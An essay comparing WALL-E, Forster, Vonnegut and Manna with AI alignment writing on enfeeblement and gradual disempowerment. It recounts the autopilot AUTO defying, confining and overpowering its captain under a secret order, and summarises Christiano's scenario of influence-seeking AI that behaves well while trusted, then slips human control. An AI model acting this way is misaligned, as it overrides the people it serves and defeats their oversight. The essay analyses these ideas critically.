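The autopilot, AUTO, steers the ship. It is a ship's wheel with a single red eye, and it slides along rails in the ceiling of the bridge. It appears behind every earlier captain in the portraits on McCrea's wall.

When EVE reports that she has found a plant, a recorded message plays from Shelby Forthright, the company's long-dead chief executive. He congratulates Captain McCrea and explains that the holo-detector will send the ship home once somebody puts the plant inside it. But EVE's storage compartment is empty because AUTO had its assistant, the small robot GO-4, remove the plant. McCrea is nervous about Earth, and he is privately relieved that things can go back to normal.

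The captain gets curious about some dirt WALL-E has left on his hand and asks the computer to analyse it. The answer includes the word "earth", so he asks what that means, then stays up half the night asking about the sea, farms and dancing. The computer could have told him all this at any time, but he had never had a reason to ask.

Meanwhile GO-4 puts the plant in an escape pod and sets the pod to self-destruct. WALL-E saves the plant, and EVE brings it to Captain McCrea, who tells AUTO to switch on the holo-detector. AUTO refuses and says the reason is classified. When McCrea orders it to explain, it plays a second message, which Forthright sent in 2110, the year the cruise should have ended. Forthright tells the autopilots that rising toxicity has made life on Earth unsustainable and that staying in space will be easier for everyone than fixing the problem. He therefore gives them order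 A113, which is to take control of everything and never return.

McCrea points out that the message is nearly 700 years old and that the plant proves Forthright wrong. AUTO calls this irrelevant. When it adds that the passengers will survive on the Axiom, McCrea shouts, "I don't want to survive! I want to live!" AUTO then locks McCrea in his quarters, gives WALL-E a crippling electric shock and drops him and EVE down the rubbish chute.

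AUTO does exactly what a person told it to do and has no ambitions of its own. The Dish's *Only Connect*, which compares the film with "The Machine Stops", says that the systems break down in both, but AUTO isn't malfunctioning. The trouble is in Forthright's order, which gave toxicity as its reason but did not say that it should lapse if the toxicity did. He set no date for a review, and once he was dead nobody had the authority to withdraw the order. He also kept it from the captains, who might have questioned it. Asimov's Machines also keep power for people's own good, but they treat everything that happens as new data, while AUTO has no way to take new data into account.

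Nobody cancelled the search for plants, so probes kept visiting Earth every year under the original plan to go home, even though A113 had ended that plan. The flaw stayed hidden for so long because every probe before EVE came back with nothing. The two instructions never conflicted, and AUTO looked like an obedient first mate.

Captain McCrea's evidence is weaker than he thinks. One seedling that sprouted inside a refrigerator shows that something can grow on Earth, but not that thousands of people can eat, drink and breathe there. A sensible autopilot might have asked for more probes and soil tests. The film proves McCrea right by showing a field of green shoots beyond the rubbish towers, but he could not have known about them. AUTO's main mistake is refusing to let any discovery change its mind about staying.

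This failure is separate from the passengers' loss of ability. If they had jogged every morning and read widely about Earth, they would still have been stuck in space, because AUTO would still have hidden the plant. If Forthright had never sent the second message, the ship could have gone home as soon as a probe found a plant, but its passengers still wouldn't have been able to walk down the ramp.

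Each problem makes the other harder to notice. A captain who only reads announcements has no reason to come across order A113, which he would have found within a week if he had planned the ship's route himself. Because the order rules out returning to Earth, nobody aboard needs the skills to live there.

### What Andrew Stanton said he meant

Stanton, the director, told Christianity Today that he wanted to show people so absorbed by distractions that they had lost touch with whoever was next to them, and that he saw them as "victims of this system". He told WORLD, a Christian magazine, that he had started by asking what would happen if people had their food and health care taken care of, had nothing to fill their time but a permanent holiday, and related to each other only indirectly. He spent much of the film's publicity tour denying that it was about rubbish or obesity.

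Andrew Stanton said in CinemaBlend's *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton* that his theme was "irrational love defeats life's programming". WALL-E and EVE go beyond what they were built to do, while people use habits and routines to avoid the messiness of dealing with each other. He chose rubbish because he had to explain an empty planet in under a minute without dialogue, and even a small child understands a dump. He conceded in Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on 'Wall-E'* that the film had begun to match the headlines eerily by the time he was finishing it.

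Stanton treats the passengers' habits and AUTO's order as two kinds of programming, but they differ in the plot. A broken screen is enough to free Mary from her routine, because nothing in her depends on that routine. Affection has no effect on AUTO, and the captain has to switch it off.

The idea for the passengers' bodies came from an adviser to NASA, who told Stanton that astronauts on a long voyage would lose bone unless the ship simulated gravity exactly right, and joked that they might end up as big blobs. Stanton took the joke literally at first and made the humans wobbling lumps of jelly who had forgotten that they were human. This was too bizarre, so he turned them into giant babies with no reason to grow up.

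### Fat bodies as a sign of decline

Many viewers saw the passengers as fat people rather than babies. Fat-acceptance activists, who had heard reports from test screenings, began complaining to Disney months before the release, according to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days. A blog review, *Wall-E* (2008), calls the film an utter delight apart from its "rampant fat-phobia".

Daniel Engber made the fullest case against the film's portrayal of fat people in Slate's *Fat-E*. He argues that the film uses a fat body to stand for a greedy culture, and that this works only for viewers who already believe fat people are weak-willed, lazy and stupid. The passengers drink cupcakes from cups, never exercise, watch screens all day and can barely read. Engber counters that genes account for as much as 80 per cent of the variation in body weight, and that obesity in America is most common among the poorest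 people, who consume less than the thin and wealthy do.

The environmental magazine Grist replied that the 80 per cent figure compares people who live in the same environment, so it can't explain why obesity has risen so steeply within a few decades. The Axiom is a good illustration of this. In the simplest model,

share due to genes = genetic variation / (genetic variation + environmental variation)

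If genetic variation in weight is 80 units and environmental variation is 20, the genetic share is 80 per cent. Everyone aboard the Axiom has the same chair and cups, so environmental variation is close to zero and the genetic share rises to nearly 100 per cent. Genes would then account for almost all the differences in weight between passengers, even though the ship had made all of them heavier than their ancestors.

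Grist therefore has the better argument about causes, but Engber's point about poverty is still valid. If the people who consume least are often the heaviest, body size is a bad symbol for consumption.

The film's defenders can also say that it presents the ship and the company as responsible. The passengers did not design the chairs or write A113, and the film portrays them sympathetically. When the deck tilts during the final fight, John and Mary let go of their chairs to catch a group of sliding toddlers. Engber had considered this defence and thought it condescending, because it treats fat people as dupes whom a corporation tricked into lethargy.

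*Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* (2013), an essay in the journal *The Scholar & Feminist Online*, gives a better reason why the defence falls short. It places the film alongside research and policy that blame obesity on people's surroundings, such as the lack of grocery shops and parks, and New York's attempt to ban large sodas. It argues that fat in the film still "represents modernity gone awry". Blaming the ship absolves the passengers, but the film still uses their bodies to show the audience that the ship is bad. Stanton's good intentions don't change this. He picked rubbish because everyone would understand it at a glance, and the audience is meant to understand the bodies just as quickly.

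The treatment of disability has a similar problem. In the film, sitting in a powered chair means passivity and standing up means taking charge, though plenty of people who use powered chairs make all their own decisions. The plot doesn't really support this symbolism either, because McCrea becomes a proper captain before he gets to his feet. While he still can't stand, he rewires a console to broadcast to the whole ship, tricks AUTO by pretending to hold the plant when it is only a projected picture, hangs on to the wheel as it thrashes, and hits the button that raises the holo-detector.

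### How quickly the passengers recover

AUTO tips the ship, throws Captain McCrea to the floor and starts to close the holo-detector, but WALL-E wedges himself underneath to keep it open. The passengers, watching on giant screens, gasp and cheer as McCrea stands up. He takes a few unsteady steps and switches AUTO from automatic to manual. People and robots pass the plant along to EVE, who puts it in the detector, and the ship jumps to Earth within seconds. EVE repairs WALL-E. The passengers totter out into the sunlight, and McCrea, who believes pizza grows on plants, teaches the children about farming.

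Stanton told Movie Mom that he loved the idea of showing humanity's new start as an infant becoming a toddler. But at a test screening in 2007, he felt that about half the audience expected everyone to die out soon after the film ended. To reassure them, Pixar added an animated credits sequence that moves through the history of art, from cave painting onwards. In it, people and robots plant crops, fish and build together, and the seedling grows into a tree.

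The doubters had good reason to question whether the captain could walk. Stanton says the bone loss that gave him the idea is permanent: "You won't get it back." A man who has never walked also could not cross a tilting bridge on his first attempt.

The children's prospects are better. Stanton also explained the passengers by neoteny, the persistence of childlike features in adults, which he took to mean that people stop developing parts they don't need. But 700 years is only about 28 generations, far fewer than the thousands that shaped Wells's Eloi, and children do not inherit muscles wasted by disuse. A baby born on the Axiom would probably learn to walk without a hover chair. The film is too optimistic about the adults who leave the ship, but it may be about right for their grandchildren.

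Skills are a harder case because nobody alive has ever grown food. The settlers have to learn from the ship's records, and the pizza plants show how much a beginner can misunderstand. Records also leave out what farmers know by touch and habit, as the cotton graders in Asimov's story do. But unlike Forster's characters, the settlers still have working machines. The Axiom can keep feeding them while the first crops fail, and the robots can dig. This gives the settlers the years they may need to learn to farm well.

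McCrea turns off only the autopilot, so his passengers still depend on robots after they land, and the credits show robots working beside them to the end. The passengers have regained a part in the work and a limited say over where they live. McCrea decides to return to Earth without asking anyone, and when he raises the holo-detector, the chairs carry sleeping passengers from their cabins to the deck whether they want to go or not.

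The same safety net could also undo the recovery. Settlers who can still eat aboard the ship have little need to farm, and the crowd in *Player Piano* started repairing its machines within hours of smashing them. The film relies on the passengers preferring the work, as Jake does in *Manna*. That is believable for McCrea, who was bored and has just learned about farming, but less so for his passengers, who had never complained about their meals in cups.

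## How the stories make slow loss visible

In WALL-E, the Axiom's passengers never complain about meals in cups because none of them has ever eaten any other way. Their loss is hard to put into a story because a scene needs something to change while somebody is watching, and a loss spread over generations happens too slowly for the people living through it to notice.

Suppose each generation has 5 per cent less of some ability than its parents had. No child seems much weaker or more ignorant than its parents. But after 28 generations, about the length of the Axiom's cruise, people have only about 24 per cent of the original ability (0.95^28). Only someone who could compare the first generation with the last would see the difference.

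A loss can also go unnoticed after a much shorter time. In *Player Piano*, Paul Proteus recorded Rudy Hertz only about thirteen years before the story opens, but his secretary, Katharine Finch, already finds it incredible that people once worked at the machines. Paul tells her that she is too young to know anything but the present. He does remember the old days, but largely in terms of faulty parts, which makes him less likely to miss the happiness workers once had. He explains that workers' troubles used to show up in the products, and so did their happiness. Every year the number of rejects rose from around 5 December until Christmas.

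Slow losses also come with things that people want. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts their visions of AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. It pairs the hope for ease, a life free of work, with the fear of becoming obsolete. The hope that AI will gratify people's desires goes with the fear that people will no longer need each other. Longer life goes with losing one's identity, and power over others goes with an uprising by the machines. In this scheme, the idea of control connects each hope to its fear.

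Forster, Vonnegut, Brain and Pixar write mostly about ease and obsolescence, which are harder to dramatise than the uprising in a takeover story because they can be the same condition. A robot that attacks its owner has plainly stopped serving him, but a passenger in a hover chair in WALL-E is both at ease and obsolete. The writer has to show both, although the passenger feels only the ease.

### A dropped Book and an unnamed constellation

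Forster shows the loss by staying close to Vashti, who is content, and letting readers notice what she doesn't. On the gangway to the air-ship, the man in front of her drops his copy of the Book of the Machine. The floor of his room would lift it back to him, but the gangway can't, so the Book lies where it fell. The passengers stop, and instead of picking it up, the man feels the muscles of his arm to see how they have failed him. Then someone says they will be late, and they all go aboard, Vashti treading on the pages.

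In "The Machine Stops," the passengers worship the Book, but when one of them drops his copy, they can't pick it up. Readers notice the missing action themselves, so the narrator doesn't have to tell them how far these people have declined. The next morning, Vashti and the attendant congratulate each other on how far humanity has advanced, thanks to the Machine. Forster identifies the man who repeats their words from the passage only as the passenger who dropped his Book.

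UnHerd's essay finds that "The Machine Stops" largely lacks the eye for concrete detail and individual character in Forster's novels. That is fair to most of the cast, since only Vashti and Kuno have names. But the dropped Book is a concrete detail of this kind, and it is more effective than the narrator's instructions to think of Vashti as having no teeth or hair.

The method has a limit, because a contented character can reveal only the losses that readers have not yet suffered themselves. Kuno describes some stars to his mother, Vashti. Four of them form an oblong, three lie across the middle, and three more hang below. He thinks they look like a man with a belt and a sword, and he has to explain what swords were for. He is describing Orion, but neither he nor the narrator ever uses the name. Readers who recognise the constellation can see that a whole civilisation has forgotten it, but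 other readers are in the same position as Vashti, who tells her friends that she doubts there is much in the idea.

Forster's argument requires that sensible people took each step toward Vashti's way of life. But she can also make readers feel superior, because it is easy to conclude that only a fool would end up like her. Forster partly corrects for this through his narrator, who includes himself when he says that "our race" long ago accepted something good enough in place of real contact.

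The *WALL-E* script has a comic version of the gangway scene. An old printed manual slides out of a console, and Captain McCrea misreads "manual" as a name and asks Manuel to relay the instructions. AUTO hooks a handle under the cover and opens it for him. McCrea then lifts the cover himself and is delighted. He learns to open a book within seconds of seeing it done, while Forster's passengers have nobody to show them how to act. The same kind of scene can therefore show people as either helpless or ignorant, depending on whether anyone gets to try.

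### The Shah's questions

Vonnegut relies more on outsiders, the first of which is a cat that Paul brings into the Ilium Works to catch mice. When the automatic sweeper sounds its buzzer, Paul steps out of its way and thinks no more about it. The cat doesn't know to move, so she stands her ground and the sweeper swallows her. She survives but dies on the electric fence while trying to get out. Her panic shows how thoroughly Paul has adapted to a building where living things have to keep clear of the machinery.

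In *Player Piano*, the Shah of Bratpuhr is a visitor who asks about what he sees. He leads a sect of six million people and is touring America to see what he can learn. After three days his guide, Ewing Halyard, understands five of his expressions without the interpreter, and three of those mean "where", "what" and "why".

When the Shah asks who owns the slaves mending the road, Halyard explains that they are citizens, with free speech and the vote, who work for the government because machines now do their old jobs better. He then praises the average man's standard of living, but the interpreter has no word for an average man. When Halyard describes one, the Shah recognizes him as a *Takaru*, a slave. Halyard insists on the word "citizen", which the Shah happily accepts as the English for *Takaru*. At the next delay, the Shah tries out his new word while Halyard is shouting at some workers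 to move their wheelbarrows, and one of them moves the wheelbarrows and spits in Halyard's face.

A critical essay, *Kurt Vonnegut's Player Piano*, calls the Shah a discerning visitor who correctly identifies the citizens as slaves. He is only half right, because nobody owns these men, and few slaves could spit at a high official and expect to go back to work. But Halyard's list of rights doesn't answer the Shah's observation that large groups of men are doing small jobs that someone else has found for them. The Shah's own country contains only an elite and *Takaru*, so he would probably find slaves anywhere, but this habit of thought happens to be useful in Ilium.

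At the dedication of EPICAC XIV, the President declares that the wisest man who ever lived was like a worm beside it. The Shah takes him at his word, kneels before the machine and sings it a riddle that his people say only an all-wise god can answer. EPICAC hums and clicks. The President says that nobody can just talk to a computer, then checks with the chief engineer. The Shah leaves in disgust, calling EPICAC *baku*, the word for a neighbouring tribe's idols of mud and straw. His riddle is an absurd test of a computer, and a modern chatbot would answer it, but he is the only person in the cavern who tries to find out whether the machine deserves the reverence and humility that the President has just professed from a script.

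Vonnegut's best question in *Player Piano*, which chatbots have not made obsolete, is "What are people for?" if machines can do all the work society needs. Splice Today's *A Social Satire in 1952* identifies this question as the point where the novel becomes relevant beyond its own decade. People normally ask what tools are for, and EPICAC already treats people like tools when it sorts the useful from the useless. The rebels accept the question and answer that people can't be happy unless they feel useful. Another possible reply is that people don't exist to serve a purpose, and that machines exist to serve them. Someone inside the system is unlikely to reach either answer, because Ilium's personnel machines have already decided what people are for before anyone asks.

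### Portraits and version numbers

A series of pictures lets an audience see the start and the result of a slow loss together. In *WALL-E*, the camera moves along a wall of captains' portraits in Captain McCrea's cabin, each labelled with the man's years of service. Each captain is heavier and softer than the last. The final portrait is of McCrea, who is snoring in bed below it. If the pictures in a series are five generations apart and each generation loses 5 per cent of some trait, each sitter has about 23 per cent less of it than the one before. That difference is easy to see, even though no parent and child looked very different.

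The film returns to the wall of captains' portraits after AUTO refuses to take the ship home. McCrea has slept beneath them for years, but it takes this quarrel to make him notice that AUTO is in the background of every one, a little closer to the captain each time. He looks over his shoulder and finds it right behind him. Viewers could have spotted AUTO's approach when the portraits first appeared, but the captains' changing bodies drew their attention.

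The captains' portraits in WALL-E show the bodies and the autopilot changing together but not the cause, so they suggest that the captains' softness let AUTO take over. But in the plot, AUTO's power comes from order A113, which would have constrained a fit captain just as much.

Paul has a similar picture on his office wall, a photograph of the workshop Edison set up in Ilium in 1886. The workers, most of them from nearby farms, stand shoulder to shoulder in stiff collars and derby hats, and the sweepers look as proud as the machinists. Paul can compare them with the Works outside, where he is such a rare sight that an old man across the river stops rocking in his chair to look at him. But Vonnegut adds that the photographer seems to have been used to photographing sports teams and fraternal societies, so some of the pride may be a pose, and the picture may make the loss look larger than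 it was.

The version numbers in *Manna* mark the stages of change in a workplace, as the portraits do for the captains, but the numbers record causes. By version 4.0, software that began by telling people when to mop the floor can telephone them at home, fire them and time them. Brain covers these changes in a few pages. The numbers also sound harmless, because people expect a new version of a program to be better than the old one. But numbering the changes makes them look separate, even though they depend on each other. A phone call from version 2.0, for example, becomes an order only after later versions have made it dangerous to refuse.

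Jake, the narrator of Manna, learns almost as much by comparing two workplaces at the same moment. His friend Brian tells him that everyone in the discount store takes breaks alone. Jake realises only then that Burger-G staggers its breaks too, which he had never thought about.

EPICAC's numerals work less well as a record. EPICAC I persuaded people that it should plan a war, and EPICAC XIV decides how many door knobs the country may have in peacetime. At some point between the two, an emergency measure became a permanent government, but the even count from one to fourteen doesn't show when. Halyard, on his thirty-seventh visit, doesn't tell the Shah either, and recites figures about wire and vacuum tubes instead.

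### Four endings, and what they leave out

All four works add a dramatic event to a slow process.

| Work | Steps that cause the loss | Closing event | What the event reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | Specialists each understand less of the whole, and people get used to faults | Breakdown | Nobody can repair the Machine or live without it |
| *Player Piano* | Engineers record workers' skills, and a computer takes over planning | Failed revolt | People miss making and mending things, and start to rebuild the machines |
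| *Manna* | Software takes over management, then robots take the jobs | Rescue | Similar machines can support people well under different owners |
| *WALL-E* | A five-year holiday never ends, and a secret order forbids going home | Return | Passengers can still stand up and help each other |

A breakdown can add excitement to a story and also show how dependent its characters are. Calling people dependent is a claim about what would happen if their machines stopped, and while the machines are running, capable and helpless people can look exactly alike. Hospitals test their emergency generators by deliberately cutting the mains supply, and Forster tests a whole civilisation in a similar way by stopping the machine it relies on.

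Imagining a story without an event can show whether the event caused a loss or only revealed it. If the beds in "The Machine Stops" had appeared as usual, there would still have been nobody who understood the Machine. The night the beds failed to appear, from which the narrator dates the collapse of humanity, was when people discovered the loss. The turning point, if there was one, came years earlier and looked unremarkable. Without the revolt in *Player Piano*, Ilium would have carried on as before, and without the two women and their catalogue in *Manna*, Jake would have stayed in his dormitory. *WALL-E* is different because one of its causes, Forthright's order never to return, is itself an event.

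Forster needed the breakdown to end *The Machine Stops*, but it makes the Machine's failure look like the danger. Vashti would have stayed just as ignorant if the Machine had run perfectly for another thousand years. The return to Earth in *WALL-E* makes recovery seem as sudden as the discovery that something was wrong, because the ship is home within seconds of McCrea flicking a switch from automatic to manual. In *Manna*, help comes from another country, which shows readers what to hope for but not what anyone in America could have done when the software was at version 2.0.

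The revolt in *Player Piano* turns a process with no clear culprit into a battle with two sides. Paul understands the process better before he joins the revolt, when he thinks of the human situation as "such a logical, intelligently arrived-at botch" that he can't see how history could have led anywhere else.

Vonnegut seems to have done this deliberately, because he gives his rebels the same problem. They first post a letter in Paul's name to officials and engineers, arguing that machines replace people wherever this saves money and that nobody considers whether people want it. The letter describes a slow process plainly, and it has almost no effect. Paul's superior, Kroner, says it sounded wonderful until you tried to make sense of it, and the authorities classify it as top secret, though one senior engineer, Baer, quits after reading it.

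The revolt gets everyone's attention. Afterwards its chief organiser, a minister called Lasher, admits that he put the odds against winning at about a thousand to one. He cared that they had tried, "for the record". Paul realises that Lasher has spent his life dealing in symbols and created the revolution as one. But the revolt is a much worse explanation than the letter. Someone who saw only the smashed bakery and the burning museum could conclude that the people of Ilium hated machines, yet the next morning they are queuing for Orange-O.

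*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) acknowledges that apocalyptic stories may undermine public confidence in useful AI, but argues that fiction also helps people reason publicly about such scenarios, so that they can dismiss unfounded fears and consider far-fetched ones fairly. This works only if they reason about the right part of the story. A reader may sensibly decide that beds will never fail all over the world on one night, and then mistakenly dismiss Forster's whole warning. His argument about repair applies equally to a single waterworks whose last experienced engineer has retired.

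Cave and Dihal argue that ideas about AI can influence how people develop and regulate it, even when those ideas have little to do with the real technology. If they are right, how these stories end matters in practice. People who picture the danger as a breakdown will probably ask for backup generators, and may not think to ask whether new engineers are being trained.

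## How AI alignment writers use the stories

The best-known argument about enfeeblement also centers on the worry that people may stop training the engineers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made it in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping powerful AI under human control. He and several later alignment writers cite the old stories to show what they mean by enfeeblement. Others expect a similar future for a different reason without mentioning the stories, and a few have written new stories.

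### Russell's cruise ship

Knowledge of how to run a hospital or a power grid is useful only if somebody understands it well enough to act on it. Books can store it, but each generation still has to teach the next. Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on this, or roughly ten years for each of the hundred billion people who have ever lived. They did it largely because they had to. If machines can both store the knowledge and act on it, that practical need disappears, and a generation that never learned it can't teach it to the next.

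People would then be passengers on what Russell calls a "cruise ship run by machines", and the machines would work properly. Russell raises enfeeblement late in the book, after explaining how to build AI that does what people want, because he thinks it could happen even if that works. Better engineering can't make people want to learn, so he looks to culture for a remedy. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) describes this remedy as an ethos of "autonomy, agency, and ability".

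*WALL-E* is the story Russell names at this point in the book, and an earlier chapter discusses the ban on machines in *Erewhon*. He used the film again in a 2023 CNN interview, saying that its humans become "infantilized and enfeebled" because robots run their civilisation and they have no incentive to learn how. He has recommended Forster for longer, and the notes to his podcast interview with Sam Harris (2016) list "The Machine Stops" as the story they discussed. In another interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell calls it "a pretty good exploration" of the problem and jokes that Forster invented the online lecture course in 1909.

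*WALL-E* only partly supports Russell's argument. The passengers have no practical reason to learn anything, as he says, but Captain McCrea stays up half the night asking about farms and the sea because he is curious, even though the ship runs well without him. Russell would probably reply that people have to be taught curiosity too, since he says in the same interview as the joke about Forster that scientific curiosity isn't natural and took thousands of years of culture to emerge. "The Machine Stops" suits his argument better, because the Machine's reliability leaves each generation with no reason to learn how it works.

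### What enfeeblement came to include

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists enfeeblement as one of eight speculative hazards, alongside weaponisation and deception. It describes know-how eroding as people delegate increasingly important functions to machines, until humanity "loses the ability to self-govern", and compares this to *WALL-E*. An appendix explains why people would delegate so much. AI does the work faster and more cheaply, organisations hand over control to keep up with each other, and displaced workers find it hard to re-enter automated industries. After that, few people have any reason to acquire skills.

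This account differs from Russell's because competition comes first and weakness follows. *WALL-E* is an odd illustration of it, since Buy n Large owns every company and government in the film and has no competitors. The comparison also blurs the loss of know-how with the loss of self-government, since Forthright's secret order, not their lack of know-how, stops the passengers from governing themselves.

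Some alignment researchers also treat enfeeblement as a cause of other disasters. People whose judgement has weakened might mishandle dangerous inherited technologies, including ones much older than AI. One proposed safeguard is to keep measuring attention span, literacy, numeracy and working memory to detect a general decline. Vashti's world relied only on complaints, and people stopped complaining once they were used to a fault. Alignment researchers have also rediscovered Butler's test of dependence. Switching off a faulty system is a good plan for a simple machine, but it is hardly practical when the system distributes a country's food.

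*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, gives the most detailed account of how enfeeblement might reinforce itself. Each decision to let AI plan a route, draft a letter or choose an investment is reasonable by itself. But people who stop practising a skill also become worse at telling when the machine's advice is bad, so they check it less and delegate more. AI companions, which require no compromise, leave people with fewer friends to turn to in a crisis. Organisations that automate decisions about loans, jobs and medical care remove the officials who might once have taken an individual's side. Grey and Segerie think that past some threshold, reversing this dependence may become practically impossible.

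A loop that reinforces itself doesn't necessarily run away, though. Suppose people hand over 10 per cent of their decisions to AI, and the loss of practice leads them to hand over half as much again, then half of that, and so on. The total is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 per cent.

If each round of delegation is half as large as the one before, people end up delegating twice as much as they meant to and then stop. They hand over everything only if each round is about as large as the last, and Grey and Segerie don't estimate the ratio between rounds. They too refer readers to *WALL-E*, saying the outcome "somewhat" resembles the humans in the film. The qualifier is sensible. Those humans stand up, overrule the autopilot and start farming within days, so the film is a poor picture of an irreversible loss.

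Rousse thinks this whole line of writing has misjudged what people stand to lose, because losing the capacity to care would be worse than losing knowledge. Rousse uses "care" to mean a set of skills that people have to keep practising, not a warm feeling, and in this sense a drug cartel cares about its business. One skill is letting something unexpected strike you as important. Another is turning a vague sense that something is off into words that others can use, as women did when they coined the phrase "sexual harassment" and could then organise against it. People also have to commit themselves without any guarantee of success, and keep up the requests, promises and apologies that let them do things together. An AI system that removes every uncertainty and drafts every message takes away the occasions to practise these skills. Rousse wants designers to help users work out what matters to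 them instead of catering to what they already want.

Rousse names no fiction, but Forster wrote scenes that fit the argument closely. Vashti's friend is bothered by a jarring noise but never turns her unease into a question that somebody could investigate. Kuno has all four skills. He is struck by the stars, finds words for what is wrong, risks Homelessness to see the surface, and tries to persuade his mother. He still dies with everyone else, because neither he nor anyone he could ask knows how to mend the Machine. If more people had cared as he did while the communication lines still worked, some of them might have relearned the system before the night the air fails, when only that knowledge would help.

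### Institutions that stop needing people

In the enfeeblement argument, people lose control because they become less capable. Other alignment writers think people could lose control even if they remain capable.

"What failure looks like" (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives an early version of the argument that people could gradually lose control to machines. Machine learning works best where someone can measure success, so it is easier to train a system to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. In Christiano's scenario, the measurements and the real goals improve together for a while, and people correct the worst gaps as they notice them. But as the systems get better at producing good figures, the figures become less reliable. Companies report profits that come increasingly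 from manipulating their customers, and investors grow rich on paper while having less and less influence on the world. People still give instructions, but these gradually stop having any effect. Christiano doubts there will be a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Vonnegut's automatic saloon has the same gap between a measure and what people want, but its customers left because they could tell they weren't enjoying themselves and had somewhere else to drink. Christiano worries about a society in which people can't tell that something is wrong and have no alternative.

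The second half of Christiano's essay adds a danger absent from the four older works. Training may accidentally produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, since such a system has good reason to perform well while people are deciding how much to trust it. These systems could behave usefully for years, until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock makes a few of them fail, their failures set off others, and people can't regain control. Christiano's slow loss therefore ends in a breakdown, as Forster's does, but some of the machines have been pursuing their own goals. The essay mentions none of the four works, but it takes the labels for its two halves from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper and not a bang.

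Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even without influence-seeking systems. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, protesting and choosing what to buy. But these institutions also can't function without people. They mainly claim that this dependence does more to keep institutions serving people than anyone realizes, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

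People depend on the economy, and the economy depends on their work and spending. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. A person can reliably buy coffee because thousands of strangers want wages, and can pay for it because somebody wants that person's work. If AI does the work, most households lose their wages, and with them the power to decide what the economy produces.

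States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from taxes on company profits. Closing its technical colleges would save 5 units a year, but wages would eventually fall by 10 per cent, and it would lose 8 units of tax. Even ministers who care nothing about students will keep the colleges open. Now suppose that AI does most of the work, so that wages bring in 10 units and profits bring in 90. Closing the colleges still saves 5 units but now loses only 1 unit of tax. The voters and ministers haven't changed, and students can still vote, but the government no longer has a financial reason to keep the colleges open.

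Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to weaken too. Politicians who don't understand a complicated AI-run administration will ask AI systems what to do, what the law says and how to change it. A government that can staff its police and army with machines no longer has to worry that its officers will refuse an order, and it may be able to predict and stop a protest before it starts. The nearest thing to a precedent is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from oil or similar sources. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them.

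*Gradual Disempowerment* is most speculative about culture. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful ideologies could become. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat ideas among themselves, an idea could spread without living believers. The paper's early example is Sydney, an erratic persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, and newspapers reported them. Those reports entered the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same persona. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little harm.

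Competition drives this growing dependence on machines. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps its slower, human-run ministries may fall behind its rivals. One institution also can't easily make up for the failure of another. If the state supports people whose work the economy no longer needs, they come to rely on the state just as it stops relying on them.

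The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich and comfortable while their share of decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The early signs could be misleading, because in one simplified projection in the paper, wages rise for some years before they collapse.

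At one point Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to factory-farmed cattle, which depend for food and shelter on arrangements they can't understand or change. Butler found his livestock comparison reassuring because he expected machines to go on needing people. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens when machines no longer need anyone, but it cites neither Butler nor any of the four later works. It comes closest to fiction with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of a dazzling civilisation with nobody conscious in it, a "Disneyland with no children", and an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about corporations that run themselves.

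### Why *Manna* is the closest match

Forster's people and the passengers on the Axiom give up their independence for comfort. Anyone who dislikes such a world can resist a little without losing much. Kuno regains some strength by walking up and down a railway platform, and nobody gains an advantage over him by staying in an armchair. Resisting is harder under competition. If a restaurant chain keeps its managers out of principle while its rivals replace theirs with cheaper software, the chain may go bankrupt, and its managers would then lose their jobs anyway. Keeping up one's skills is good advice against enfeeblement, but it does very little about disempowerment.

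People can also have influence without ability, or ability without influence. A king who can't cook, plough or mend a roof depends on his servants but still rules them. Jake in *Manna* has a master's degree but no say in anything. Losing ability and losing influence can still reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take. A student who gives up on accountancy adds to the shortage of accountants, which gives firms another reason to automate.

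The last difference is that Forster's Machine breaks, while an economy of the kind Kulveit and colleagues fear might never break and could be doing very well by the usual economic statistics.

*Manna* matches them on all of these points. Burger-G's competitors buy the software because they can't compete without it. The people in the terrafoam dormitories are educated and healthy, but the economy no longer needs them. The robots work properly, elections still take place, and surveillance stops protests before they start. This literature also has a counterpart to the early chapters, in which people keep their jobs but take instructions through a headset. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI assistants can disempower users, suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win on speed while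 their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while humans still hold every job.

*Player Piano* comes second. Its people are capable but unneeded, and they are materially better off than their parents. But a computer and a committee decide what each factory produces, so competition doesn't push companies in the novel to automate.

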